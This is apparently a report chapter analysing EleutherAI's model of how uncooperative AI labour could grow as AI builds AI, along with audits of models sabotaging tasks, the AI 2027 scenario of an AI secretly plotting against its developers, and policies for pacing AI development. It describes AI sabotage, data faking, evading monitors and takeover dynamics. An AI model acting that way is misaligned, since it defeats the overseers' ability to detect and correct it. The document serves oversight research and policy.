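Most of the dynamical models described so far use parameters chosen for illustration. In 2026, EleutherAI published a model of human oversight whose main author, David Johnston, estimated many of the parameters from measurements of real AI systems. The model concerns the work of building future AI, which developers are increasingly handing to AI systems, including the task of finding and fixing AI misbehaviour. Oversight can keep up as AI grows if those systems mostly cooperate, but if too many don't, people lose the help they need.

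### Cooperative and uncooperative work

The model divides AI labour into a cooperative share and an uncooperative share. Behaviour counts as uncooperative if a sufficiently good later audit would flag it and it tends to make successor systems behave the same way. For example, an AI agent is uncooperative if it fakes some of the data used to train its successor and this makes the successor more likely to fake data. Cheating on a task that has no influence on later systems meets only the first condition, so it does not count as uncooperative.

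Shares are measured by task, so a system that behaves uncooperatively in 5% of its tasks adds 5% of its labour to the uncooperative share.

Relying on later audits lets the definition improve as people learn what to look for. It also provides a check on old figures. If auditors keep finding new kinds of misbehaviour in new models but stop finding more in an old one, they have probably found nearly everything the old model did wrong.

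### Growth as the clock

A forecast in calendar time would have to predict how fast AI labour will grow, which is itself disputed. EleutherAI avoids this by measuring time in growth. If *A* is the AI labour that builds AI and *A*₀ is its amount today, the clock reads

σ = ln(*A*/*A*₀)

One unit passes each time AI labour grows by a factor of about 2.7.

The speed of growth then cancels out. Suppose new uncooperative labour appears at the rate Λ*AU* and all new AI labour at the rate Λ*AF*, where Λ is the overall speed. The uncooperative share, *q*, changes at the rate Λ(*U* − *qF*), while the clock advances at the rate Λ*F*. Dividing the share's rate by the clock's gives *U*/*F* − *q*, which doesn't contain Λ. Measured on this clock, the uncooperative share therefore follows the same path in a fast takeoff as in a slow one, as long as monitoring and fixing speed up along with everything else.

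One unit of AI labour equals the human labour that builds AI today. At one unit, or "parity", removing the AI systems would halve the rate of progress. EleutherAI puts the current level at 0.2 units.

### The main equation

With people and cooperative AI equally prone to mistakes, as in the central case, the equation for the uncooperative share is

*q*′ = *γ*(*U*/*F* − *q*), where *U* = (1 − *f*)[*k*(1 − *q* + *h*) + *pq*]

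Here *q*′ is the change in *q* per unit on the growth clock. *U*/*F* is the uncooperative share of *new* labour, and *q* moves towards it. The factor *γ* reflects how quickly new systems replace old ones, so it affects how soon *q* settles but not the value it settles at.

The term *k*(1 − *q* + *h*) is leakage, meaning uncooperative labour that cooperative AI and people produce by accident. Human labour per unit of AI labour, *h*, is now 5 and shrinks towards zero as AI labour grows. The leakage rate, *k*, is 0.062, so about 6% of the effort to make cooperative systems produces uncooperative ones instead.

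The term *pq* is self-propagation. If *p* is 1, uncooperative labour reproduces itself as well as cooperative labour does.

The factor (1 − *f*) represents correction. People and cooperative AI have found and fixed a fraction *f* of current misbehaviour, which reduces both leakage and self-propagation by the same fraction. Some fixes discard the misbehaving work, as when a filter blocks an answer, and this slightly lowers the total, *F*. Others turn it into cooperative work, as when developers retrain a model.

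The fraction *f* also changes over time. Cooperative labour adds to monitoring, uncooperative labour adds to evasion, and growth brings new kinds of failure that nobody has learned to detect. So when *q* rises, *f* tends to fall, which lets *q* rise further.

Putting in the central values shows how the balance shifts.

| | Today | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Uncooperative share, *q* | 5% | 25% |
| Human labour per unit of AI labour, *h* | 5 | 0 |
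| Leakage | 0.369 | 0.047 |
| Self-propagation | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| Fraction found and fixed, *f* | 28% | 19% |
| New uncooperative labour, *U* | 0.302 | 0.241 |
| All new labour, *F* | 5.92 | 0.96 |
| Uncooperative share of new labour, *U*/*F* | 5.1% | 25.0% |

Leakage accounts for 88% of uncooperative production before fixes today, while self-propagation accounts for 84% in the long run. Existing AI systems now have little influence on their successors compared with human labour. As human labour's share of the total shrinks, whatever uncooperative AI passes on matters more.

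### Where the numbers come from

| Quantity | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Observed misbehaviour | 2.5% | Audits and monitoring of Google and OpenAI models |
| Share of misbehaviour that developers observe | 50% | Monitoring experiments (about 30–90%) and cybersecurity detection rates (about 43%) |
| Leakage, *k* | 0.062 | Calculated on the assumption that today's uncooperative share is steady |
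| Self-propagation, *p* | 1 | Theoretical argument |
| Speed of fixes | Known misbehaviour halves in 4 months | Five Anthropic model cards |
| Strength of evasion relative to monitoring | 2 | Judgement |
| Share of caught work that fixes destroy | 70% | Rule of thumb |
| Doubling time of AI labour | 5 months | Growth in revenue, computing power and algorithmic efficiency |

The 5% starting share is the observed rate (2.5%) divided by the share that developers observe (0.5), which EleutherAI has not measured directly. EleutherAI also gives no strong reason for setting evasion at twice the strength of monitoring, and says ten times would be hard to rule out. The destroyed share has the weakest evidence, but the results barely depend on it.

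The observed rate is less reliable than it looks. One of its main sources is an audit of Google's Gemini models, described in *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026). The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated tasks across 17 scenarios that gave them an incentive for sabotage. Making the scenarios more realistic and removing the nudges tended to bring the rate close to zero. A post about the audit, *testing gemini models for scheming tendencies*, reports a rate of up to 8% when the auditor tried harder to provoke misbehaviour. In one scenario, removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights cut sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%.

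These differences are large enough to reverse the forecast. If the observed rate were 0.25%, the same calibration would give a leakage rate of about 0.006 and a long-run uncooperative share below 2%. If the observed rate were 8%, leakage would be about 0.19 and the share would eventually reach 100%. The post also warns against averaging complicated behaviour into a few numbers, which a model like this has to do.

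### The central forecast

On the central path, AI labour reaches parity in about a year. The uncooperative share crosses 10% at about 10 units of AI labour, roughly 1.4 years after parity if labour keeps doubling every five months. EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily calls 10% the high-risk line. The share then rises very slowly, taking more than five years after parity to pass 20%, and settles near 25%.

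The same processes operate before and after parity, so EleutherAI argues that developers need a system that keeps correcting itself as AI takes over more of the work, rather than just aiming to reach a "handoff" to AI in good shape.

The central path is only one of many that fit the evidence. EleutherAI ran the model repeatedly, drawing seven uncertain parameters at random each time. The uncooperative share stayed below 10% in 35% of the runs. Among the runs that ended above 20%, the median run crossed 20% about 1.4 years after parity, and the fastest quarter crossed it within five months of parity.

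Like Chakraborty's percentages, the 35% figure depends on what the modeller chose to sample. The self-propagation draws were uniform between 0.85 and 1.35, so 70% of them gave uncooperative AI an advantage, even though EleutherAI's central estimate favours neither side. The leakage draws lean the other way, with about 37% at or below half the central value.

### What would keep the share below 10%

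EleutherAI tested which single changes to the central case would hold the long-run share below the high-risk line.

| Change | Size needed |
|---|---|
| Lower leakage from AI labour | About half the central value |
| Weaker self-propagation | Below 0.7 |
| More monitoring, relative to AI growth | About 3 times as much |
| Faster fixes | About 6 times as fast |
| Lower starting share, fewer human mistakes, or better human monitoring | No amount is enough |

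The result in the last row comes from the passage of time, because human labour eventually becomes a negligible part of the total and the system settles at the same share from any starting point in this range.

Monitoring and fixing work by raising *f*. When the uncooperative share is 10%, *f* is about 24% in the central case, but it has to be about 38% to stop the share from rising. At that 10% share, developers observe 43% of misbehaviour and have fixed 56% of what they observe. Tripling monitoring raises the percentage observed to about 69%, and fixing problems six times as fast raises the percentage fixed to 88%. Even instant fixes could bring the long-run uncooperative share down only to about 8%, because developers can fix only the problems they have found.

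EleutherAI concludes that safety is underfunded and suggests roughly tripling investment in it. However, the model supports tripling the *output* of monitoring work. Elsewhere, EleutherAI considers it plausible that safety output grows with the square root of effort, in which case tripling the output would take nine times the investment.

The returns could be even worse, because EleutherAI's model assumes that a unit of cooperative labour always adds the same amount of monitoring. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) instead models a race between AI capability and oversight in which each advance in oversight can make the next one harder. In one example, almost all AI labour eventually goes to oversight, yet oversight grows only about as fast as the square root of capability. The example shows why it matters how quickly oversight research gets harder, though treating the ratio of the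 two as a measure of safety is an assumption.

The model also has no direct measure of how much more capable the monitored systems are than their monitors. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimated how often weaker AI systems would successfully oversee stronger ones in four games. With a gap of 400 points on the Elo scale, used to rate chess players, success ranged from 9.4% in a war game to 51.7% in a debate, and it fell further when the overseen systems were stronger. If real monitors fall that far behind, keeping the observed share at 50% could be optimistic.

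### How well does misbehaviour reproduce itself?

Self-propagation is the important parameter with the least direct evidence, and a small change in it can completely alter the outcome. Changing only *p* in the central case and re-solving the equations gives these long-run shares.

| Self-propagation, *p* | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 16% |
| 1.00 | 25% |
| 1.02 | 30% |
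| 1.03 | 35% |
| 1.04 | 100% |

At some value of *p* between 1.03 and 1.04, the resting point disappears, leaving complete takeover as the only attractor. No foreseeable experiment could measure *p* precisely enough to distinguish 1.03 from 1.04.

The takeover at *p* = 1.04 is less alarming than it looks because it is very slow. At the central growth rate, the uncooperative share would take about 50 years to rise from 40% to 50%, while AI labour doubled more than 120 times. Five years after parity, the share would still be about a quarter or less whether *p* was 1.00 or 1.04. A takeover within a few years would require a much larger advantage for uncooperative AI, or much more leakage.

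EleutherAI argues for setting *p* at 1 on the grounds that both kinds of labour inherit most of their traits from existing training methods, and that either side could copy a successful strategy from the other. It admits that these reasons aren't decisive.

Experiments on simpler traits suggest that *p* depends on how developers train each generation. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery or contempt for humanity, and trained each new model on its predecessor's output. When each generation started from the same original model, the traits mostly faded or held steady. In one set of 270 trials using generated documents, only 12 amplified the trait. Traits grew reliably when the researchers kept training the same model to prefer its own recent answers over the original model's. Developers who regularly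 update a model on user preferences might therefore face a higher risk of amplifying traits than those who train each generation from the original model.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a harmless trait, a preference for owls, through ten generations of models. Only the first model trained on text about owls. Each later one trained on number sequences written by its predecessor. When asked to choose an animal, the first model mentioned owls every time, its immediate successors 55.6% of the time, and the tenth generation 21.1%. After the first step, the average loss was about 10% per generation. When the researchers removed the standard instructions used in training, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, though a probe of its internal activity still detected the trait. A behavioural audit can therefore miss a trait that a model still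 has.

These results suggest that traits can pass between generations but usually don't grow by themselves, which favours a value of *p* at or below 1. But the results don't cover deliberate attempts to spread a trait. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a plain-language guide to the model, calls the point at which misbehaviour can sustain itself without human help the most important thing to understand. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to worry about that point. In its model, once people can no longer penalise misaligned AI, aligned types decline relative to misaligned ones if being aligned carries any lasting disadvantage. People can prevent this by continuing to give aligned systems benefits that the others don't get. The argument would put *p* above 1 only if cooperation does put an AI system at a disadvantage.

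### Comparison with AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a detailed fictional scenario in which an AI company loses control of its models. A system called Agent-3 is flawed but doesn't work against its developers. Its successor, Agent-4, works against them and secretly plans to make the next system loyal to itself. Agent-4 multiplies effective AI labour by about seven, or 2.8 doublings, in four to six months.

EleutherAI agrees with much of the scenario, including that oversight gets harder as AI takes over more of the work and that developers can partly foresee the trouble. The main difference is leakage, which EleutherAI normally keeps constant. But to represent Agent-4, it has to raise *k* suddenly to 0.9. The uncooperative share is then about 25% at 10 units of AI labour and close to 100% at 100 units.

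In the model, such a jump should be visible because new uncooperative labour takes time to weaken monitoring, so the observed rate of misbehaviour rises before it falls. EleutherAI also built a path that reaches the same end smoothly, with no obvious warning. That path requires nearly 40% of AI labour to be uncooperative already and developers to observe about 7% of misbehaviour, which is well below the lowest figure EleutherAI considers plausible.

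In the scenario's hopeful ending, the company returns to a more understandable kind of AI, slows its progress and puts far more effort into safety. EleutherAI found that with *k* at 0.9, monitoring and the speed of fixes would both have to be 30 times their central values to hold the uncooperative share just above 10%. It estimates that the changes in the scenario would provide about a 30-fold increase. A tenfold slowdown gives safety work ten times as long for each unit of growth, and ten times the effort multiplies that gain by about 3.2, assuming square-root returns.

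This match is weak evidence for the model, because EleutherAI had to infer most of the numbers from the story. It chose 0.9 before seeing the result, but acknowledges that 0.8 or 0.99 would have fitted the text equally well and given very different answers. The model is more useful for showing that the safety effort needed depends enormously on leakage. Underestimating leakage would leave a government unprepared, and overestimating it could lead the government to impose huge burdens for little benefit.

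### The one prediction with a test

EleutherAI's model of oversight implies that newer audits should find more misbehaviour in the same AI model, because monitoring improves while the AI model does not change. Johnston checked this against Anthropic's model cards, the reports that accompany its releases. Several cards include older models' scores from Petri, an automated auditing toolkit, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). An older model's score tended to be higher in later cards.

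That fits the prediction, but it is weak evidence about whether the uncooperative share will reach 25%, because anyone who thinks audits are improving would have expected the same result. The AI model that judges the results also changed from card to card, so a stricter judge alone could have raised the scores.

Readers pointed out that more detections need not mean more misbehaviour if newer audits also flag more innocent behaviour. Johnston accepted that the argument assumes they don't, and suggested comparing the verdicts of old and new audits case by case to count correct and false alarms separately. The scores for older models also show no sign of levelling off, so researchers can't yet use them to tell how much those models really misbehaved.

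The model's other predictions remain untested. The most important is that, if safety efforts stay the same, observed misbehaviour will start to curve upward as AI does more of the work. In its model card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour compared with one of its Opus models, which is a possible early sign of this. But one comparison can't establish a trend, and EleutherAI expects a real upward curve to come with evidence of misbehaviour spreading between systems.

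### What the forecast leaves out

The model assumes that all current misbehaviour reproduces itself, which probably exaggerates the danger more than any other assumption. Almost none of it does so today, but EleutherAI expects that to change and uses the current rate of misbehaviour as a crude stand-in for the future rate of self-propagating misbehaviour. If only a tenth of misbehaviour were self-propagating, the long-run uncooperative share would be about 1.5%.

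Assuming constant rates probably makes the forecast too optimistic. A new way for misbehaviour to spread might work briefly before developers block it, and a bad spell can cause damage that a good spell doesn't undo. When EleutherAI let leakage and self-propagation vary by 20% over time, the fraction of runs that stayed below 10% fell from 35% to 25–29%. With 40% variation, it fell to 20–27%. Uncooperative labour also varies. If some of it reproduces better than the rest, that part's share will grow with each generation, raising average self-propagation.

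The model also assumes that fixes never affect cooperative work by mistake. Suppose 5% of tasks are uncooperative, and a monitor catches half of them but wrongly flags 2% of the others. In 1,000 tasks, it would flag 25 correctly and 19 wrongly. A developer that acted on every flag would lose good work on those 19 tasks, and might respond by weakening the monitor. The model can't represent this loss, so it can't show how much monitoring is worthwhile.

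Finally, developers in the model put the same proportion of effort into safety whether the observed rate is 2% or 20%. EleutherAI accepts that a high observed rate could lead real developers to move effort from building AI to safety. The 25% figure is therefore a forecast of what happens if developers don't make that change. The equations also become unreliable well before the uncooperative share reaches 25%. The equations leave out the possibility that a large uncooperative share would attack the cooperative one directly.

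Johnston puts little weight on the model's forecasts because they are very sensitive to leakage and self-propagation, and the evidence on both is very poor.

### Green, orange and red

Johnston thinks such a model would be better used as part of an early-warning system with three zones. In the green zone, the great majority of AI labour is cooperative. The orange zone is a buffer, and in the red zone people may be losing control. Researchers would need to know how fast the uncooperative share can drift and how wrong their measurements can be, so that a warning leaves enough time to act before the world reaches the red zone.

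The scheme is designed to work only from a good starting state. As long as cooperative systems are a large majority, they can do far more monitoring research than uncooperative ones can undermine. A system that could sabotage only one in 50 pieces of research would struggle to stop a new detection method from appearing. In the red zone, cooperative systems no longer have that advantage, and the instruments might wrongly show green. A green reading would therefore be reassuring only if people had other evidence that they had started in green, though a red reading would still be a reason to act.

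EleutherAI's central estimate of today's uncooperative share is 5%, but its full range runs up to 67%. The 67% figure is probably far too high, because it combines audits designed to provoke misbehaviour with the lowest plausible detection rate. Still, a scheme that depends on the starting state needs a much narrower estimate.

The model gives a rough idea of how well a simple alarm would work. Overall, 35% of sampled runs stay below the high-risk line. If officials check at parity whether observed misbehaviour is above today's 2.5%, that share is 60% among runs where it isn't and 29% among runs where it is. The same check at five units of AI labour separates the runs better, at 79% and 22%, but comes about a year later. Low observed misbehaviour can't prove that a run is good, however long it lasts, because every good run in the sample has a bad one whose observed rate stays within two percentage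 points of its own indefinitely.

Auditing old models again with new tools would give better estimates, and EleutherAI recommends that developers preserve models, audits and working environments so that researchers can do this. But those estimates arrive late, and if they took a year, AI labour would more than quintuple in that time at the central growth rate, using up much of the lead time that any trigger needs. To reduce this problem, EleutherAI suggests that developers could use older, better-understood systems to build new AI and keep the newest ones for other work.

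## Does slowing AI development change where it ends up?

Slower growth would give officials more time to act on a warning, but in EleutherAI's model it wouldn't change the outcome by itself. If monitoring and fixing slowed down along with AI labour, the uncooperative share would still approach 25%, only later. A slowdown changes the outcome only if it slows some things more than others, for example by holding back AI capabilities while safety research continues.

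### Limiting the speed or the level

A pace limit caps how fast capability *C* can grow (d*C*/d*t* ≤ *r*), whereas a threshold rule requires a response *R* once capability reaches a set level *T* (if *C* ≥ *T*, do *R*).

Suppose the best models score 60 on some test and gain 3 points a month. A threshold at 100 has no effect for 13 months and might then stop progress. A pace limit of 1 point a month slows progress immediately but never stops it, so the models reach 100 after 40 months.

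Officials can therefore set a pace limit without knowing where danger begins. But they need a scale on which a one-point increase means roughly the same thing at every level. And if a score of 100 is catastrophic, a pace limit by itself only delays the catastrophe.

### The risk of waiting and the risk of the change

Whether delay helps depends on two kinds of risk that the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished in 2014. *State risk* builds up with the time people spend in a dangerous situation. *Transition risk* comes from a change itself and depends on how well people have prepared for it. A town below a cracked dam faces a state risk every day, while the repair carries a transition risk because careless work could burst the dam. The town should prepare the repair well, but not indefinitely, because the dam could fail in the meantime.

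For AI, the transition is the creation of systems far more capable than people. State risk includes wars and pandemics that such systems might help prevent, as well as harm from models already in use.

Suppose the state risk is 0.5% a year until the transition. Making the transition today carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and preparation lowers that risk at a continuous rate of 10% a year. After a delay of *D* years, the total risk is roughly

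0.5% × *D* + 20% × *e*^(−0.1*D*)

| Delay (years) | State risk | Transition risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 12.1% | 14.6% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 7.4% | 12.4% |
| 14 | 7.0% | 4.9% | 11.9% |
| 20 | 10.0% | 2.7% | 12.7% |
| 40 | 20.0% | 0.4% | 20.4% |

The best delay is about 14 years. At that point, another year of waiting adds as much state risk as it removes from the transition. (Simply adding the two risks overstates the total a little, because a world that has already suffered the catastrophe never reaches the transition. The exact minimum is 11.4%, after 14.4 years.)

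If preparation doesn't improve with time, the best delay is zero, because the transition risk stays at 20% while every year of waiting adds half a percentage point of risk. With these numbers, waiting reduces total risk only if preparation cuts the transition risk by more than 2.5% a year.

The example also assumes that a successful transition ends the state risk. If powerful AI did nothing to prevent wars or pandemics, people would face those dangers whether they delayed or not, so waiting would do much less harm.

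Estimates of how fast preparation reduces risk are guesses. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) puts the initial transition risk at 50% and supposes that alignment research lowers it by about one percentage point a year. With a state risk of 0.5% a year, a ten-year delay would lower the total risk, but only from 50% to about 45%.

### What a company does with the extra time

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents a newer model in which time alone produces only part of the preparation, and a company also builds up safety knowledge by giving computing power to safety research. The model covers the same 18-month period of rapid progress as Gan's earlier one, and ends when AI beats top experts at almost every intellectual task.

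Some of the danger comes from operating the current model (state risk) and some from each advance to a stronger one (transition risk). Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, which adds state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged. So a slowdown that produced no new safety knowledge would make a catastrophe more likely.

The effect of a pause therefore depends heavily on how the company uses its chips during it. If the company pauses for a year at the start and keeps its usual 5% of computing power on safety research, the monthly risk at every later stage falls to 36% of what it would have been. By the same formula, the figure is about 60% if the company uses all its computing power to serve customers, and about 11% if it moves the computing power for capability research into safety research.

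Gan also tests whether a government could promise both that the monthly risk will never exceed a ceiling and that no capability will arrive more than a year late. The deadline represents the time a rival would need to catch up. Without new safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous for the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months and the full reduction about 17 months, which is within the 30 months the deadline allows. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the government cannot keep both promises under any policy.

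One policy is for the company to spend a year entirely on safety and then follow its original schedule a year late. Computing power quadruples in that year, so capability research can keep to the schedule with an eighth of the total instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. The policy works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in Gan's main case. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service.

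The numbers are less solid than they look. Gan took the 75% from the AI Futures Project, along with its judgement that a safety regime could cut the risk to 40%. Gan then treated that regime as a year-long pause and calculated that each month of safety research would have to remove 8.3% of all later risk to produce the 40%. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured this rate. It is far more optimistic than the 2022 estimate, in which a year of research lowers the risk from 50% to 49%.

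### Why faster growth might be safer

Some economic models imply that slowing down could be dangerous. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) start from the premise that stagnation isn't safe if a risky technology already exists. Suppose a society has to pass through a stage of technology that carries a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year. The total risk is about 10% if this takes 50 years, and about 5% if the society moves twice as fast and takes 25. A society that stopped halfway would keep facing the annual risk and would almost certainly suffer the catastrophe eventually.

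Growth also makes people richer. An extra dollar of consumption then matters less to them and survival matters more, so a sensible government spends more on safety. Annual risk can rise at first and then fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth makes the safer period come sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth raises consumption without raising total risk.

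This is a good argument against slowing technology in general, but a much weaker one against slowing AI. In the previous version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) state the result for a "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which every kind of technology speeds up. Slowing AI alone would hold back one source of danger while vaccines and other defences kept improving. It would do harm mainly where those defences depend on better AI.

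The result also has exceptions. According to an earlier abstract of *Existential Risk and Growth*, acceleration can raise the total risk if governments fail badly enough or if acceleration itself adds enough danger. Rivalry could cause governments to fail in this way. In a 2019 forum discussion of the model, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that fear of falling behind an enemy can drive spending on dangerous technology no matter how rich a society becomes.

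Other models give the opposite result because they make different assumptions about what ends the danger. *The Economics of p(doom)* includes a case in which extinction risk builds up as consumption grows and powerful AI does nothing to reduce it, so faster growth raises the risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) considers a programme that speeds up science by a year and so adds a year to the time spent in a period of heightened danger. The programme lowers extinction risk overall only if it also permanently cuts the annual risk by about 2%.

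### Why developers race, and when rules help

A government that sets the growth rate for a whole society doesn't have to worry about being overtaken, but developers do. The Anh Han and colleagues have studied this problem with evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread through a population. In their basic model, from *To regulate or not* (2019), taking safety precautions costs developers money and slows them down. As *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) describes the model, disaster becomes more likely the more often the winning developer has skipped precautions.

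A one-round example with invented numbers illustrates the trap. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and precautions cost 5. If both take precautions or both skip them, each has an even chance of winning, but if only one skips them, it wins. A winner that skipped precautions has a 30% chance of a disaster that destroys the prize.

If two developers both take precautions, each can expect a payoff of 45. If only one skips them, it can expect 70 and the other a loss of 5. If both skip them, each can expect 35. This is a prisoners' dilemma, like the climate game with an uncertain threshold, so both developers would gain from a rule that forced them to take precautions.

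Now suppose the chance of disaster is only 5%. Two developers who skip precautions can each expect 47.5, so the same rule, which leaves each with 45, would make both worse off. Han and colleagues find both situations in the full model. *Evolutionary game theory* (2023) identifies a region of the model that needs regulation because safe behaviour is better for the group but doesn't spread. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), punishing all unsafe behaviour helps in that region but suppresses useful innovation in another. Punishing unsafe behaviour only when the developer had voluntarily committed to safety avoided this problem.

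An enforced pace limit would work differently from a fine because, if both developers in the example had to move at the same speed, skipping precautions would no longer win the race. At a 30% chance of disaster, a developer that skipped them could expect 35 and a careful one could expect 45, so both would choose to be careful even if nobody inspected their precautions. The regulator would still have to measure their speed, which isn't easy either.

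The example counts only the developers' own gains and losses. When a disaster would also hurt other people, precautions can be worth requiring even if the chance of disaster is much lower.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) suggests that when developers differ greatly in size and connections, regulators can change the whole group's behaviour by acting on a minority. Press coverage can also discourage unsafe development, but *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* finds that coverage fails to do so when reporting is unreliable or safety is too expensive.

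These models show when rules would help, but not which situation real developers are in. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of such work, lists basic questions as open, including how public scandals change developers' incentives and when users' trust speeds up a risky race. It also notes that many of the worst AI risks may fall first on developers and their immediate users. If so, developers have more reason to be careful than the makers of nuclear weapons had.

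### Amodei's proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face break-in also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

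Amodei's case rests on the claim that more time now allows better preparation. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers could learn little from them about those dangers. Today's models can do both. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

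In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and the conservative blog post Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) describe them:

- Companies assess the risks of each new frontier model before they train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
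- Government agencies or licensed testers examine the models, and the government can block internal use as well as release.
- Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- Companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
- An agency sets capability thresholds and blocks the training or use of models that are too capable for their protections.

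Amodei calls the last principle "pacing the frontier", but it is a set of thresholds that slows development only when safety falls behind. He prefers it to a cap on computing power. The waiting period is closer to a pace limit. It targets recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which Amodei treats as a spectrum. He wants to prevent the extreme end, where models build their successors without human involvement or understanding.

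The effect of a waiting period depends on how fast AI is improving. If each generation takes six months to build, a 90-day wait may change little, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. But if a model could build its successor in a day, a 14-day wait would limit development to about 24 generations a year, and a 90-day wait to four. The rule would therefore matter most in the runaway case that worries Amodei, though it wouldn't limit how much more capable each generation could be.

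Gan's scenario suggests that making capability research use models that are only a few months old would not slow ordinary progress much. To delay development by a year in that scenario, the research has to use models that are 21 months old.

Anthropic's own waiting period is shorter still, at 14 days, and exempts safety and security work. The company has also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the company says the delay freed staff for security work and helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. The newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that dozens of technical staff have moved from capability teams to safety and security, and that over 100 more are now following. Amodei describes all these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

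### Slow down or stop?

Amodei rejects a full stop to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that developers can make it safe. The benefits matter to him personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The delay calculation above doesn't count deaths like his father's.

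Mowshowitz replies that the danger from authoritarian states is an objection to a one-sided pause, and asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included everyone. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks developers can build AI safely, or why Amodei expects to notice in time if they can't.

Others want to stop AI development now. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until federal rules are in place. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thinks progress could still accelerate dramatically under Amodei's proposals. Researchers at the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably judge a model's future dangers, so case-by-case approval might simply authorize dangerous work. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts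 and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports all three positions. The AI Futures Project's objection is stronger against Amodei's thresholds than against a waiting period, which doesn't require anyone to judge whether a model is dangerous.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates the total delay from the 14-day wait. If six more generations separate today's models from ones that people can't control, and nothing else progresses during the waits, the rule would delay those uncontrollable models by 84 days. The same calculation for a 90-day wait gives about 18 months, which is within the "year or two" that Amodei wants. But a 90-day wait would need a law, and the 18-month estimate is generous because it also assumes that nothing else progresses during the waits.

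Much of the disagreement is about how far researchers can prepare by studying today's models. In the original example, preparation could eventually remove nearly all of the transition risk. If it can remove only half, because the remaining problems don't appear until models are stronger, the best delay is about 7 years and the total risk is 18.5%, hardly better than the 20% from going ahead at once. On that view, developers should advance in small steps and study each new model before building the next.

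The case for a long stop is stronger when the state risk is low. If it is 0.1% a year in the original example, the best delay is 30 years and the total risk falls to 4%. Someone who thinks that the world is fairly safe without advanced AI, and that researchers can keep learning from existing models, has good reason to want a stop much longer than 90 days.

### If only one developer waits

A developer that waits alone doesn't stop the others. Suppose a careful developer could lower its transition risk from 20% to 15% by waiting a year, but a rival whose model carries a 25% risk might finish first. If *q* is the chance that the rival finishes first, the total risk of waiting is 15% + 10% × *q*. Waiting is safer when *q* is below 50%.

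The chance that a rival gets there first depends on how far ahead the leading company is. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A leading company might therefore lose some of its advantage if it delayed for six weeks, and would almost certainly lose all of it if it delayed for several years. The objection about rivals is much weaker against what Anthropic has done than against a unilateral stop.

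Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do. His argument is persuasive if the rivals are about as dangerous, since stopping at least removes one source of danger and might gain time. It is less persuasive if the company that stops is much safer than the one that replaces it, although every company has an incentive to believe it is the safer one.

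A law would put American companies on an equal footing, but Hot Air objects that it wouldn't bind Chinese developers, who have a model close behind a leading OpenAI model on one index. Amodei's answer is, in effect, to slow both sides by combining the law with export controls on chips and equipment, a block on remote access to data centres, and better protection against theft and copying. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* reports that Anthropic had gone further in June by suggesting a global mechanism that could slow or even pause development, with a credible way to check that the leading companies complied.

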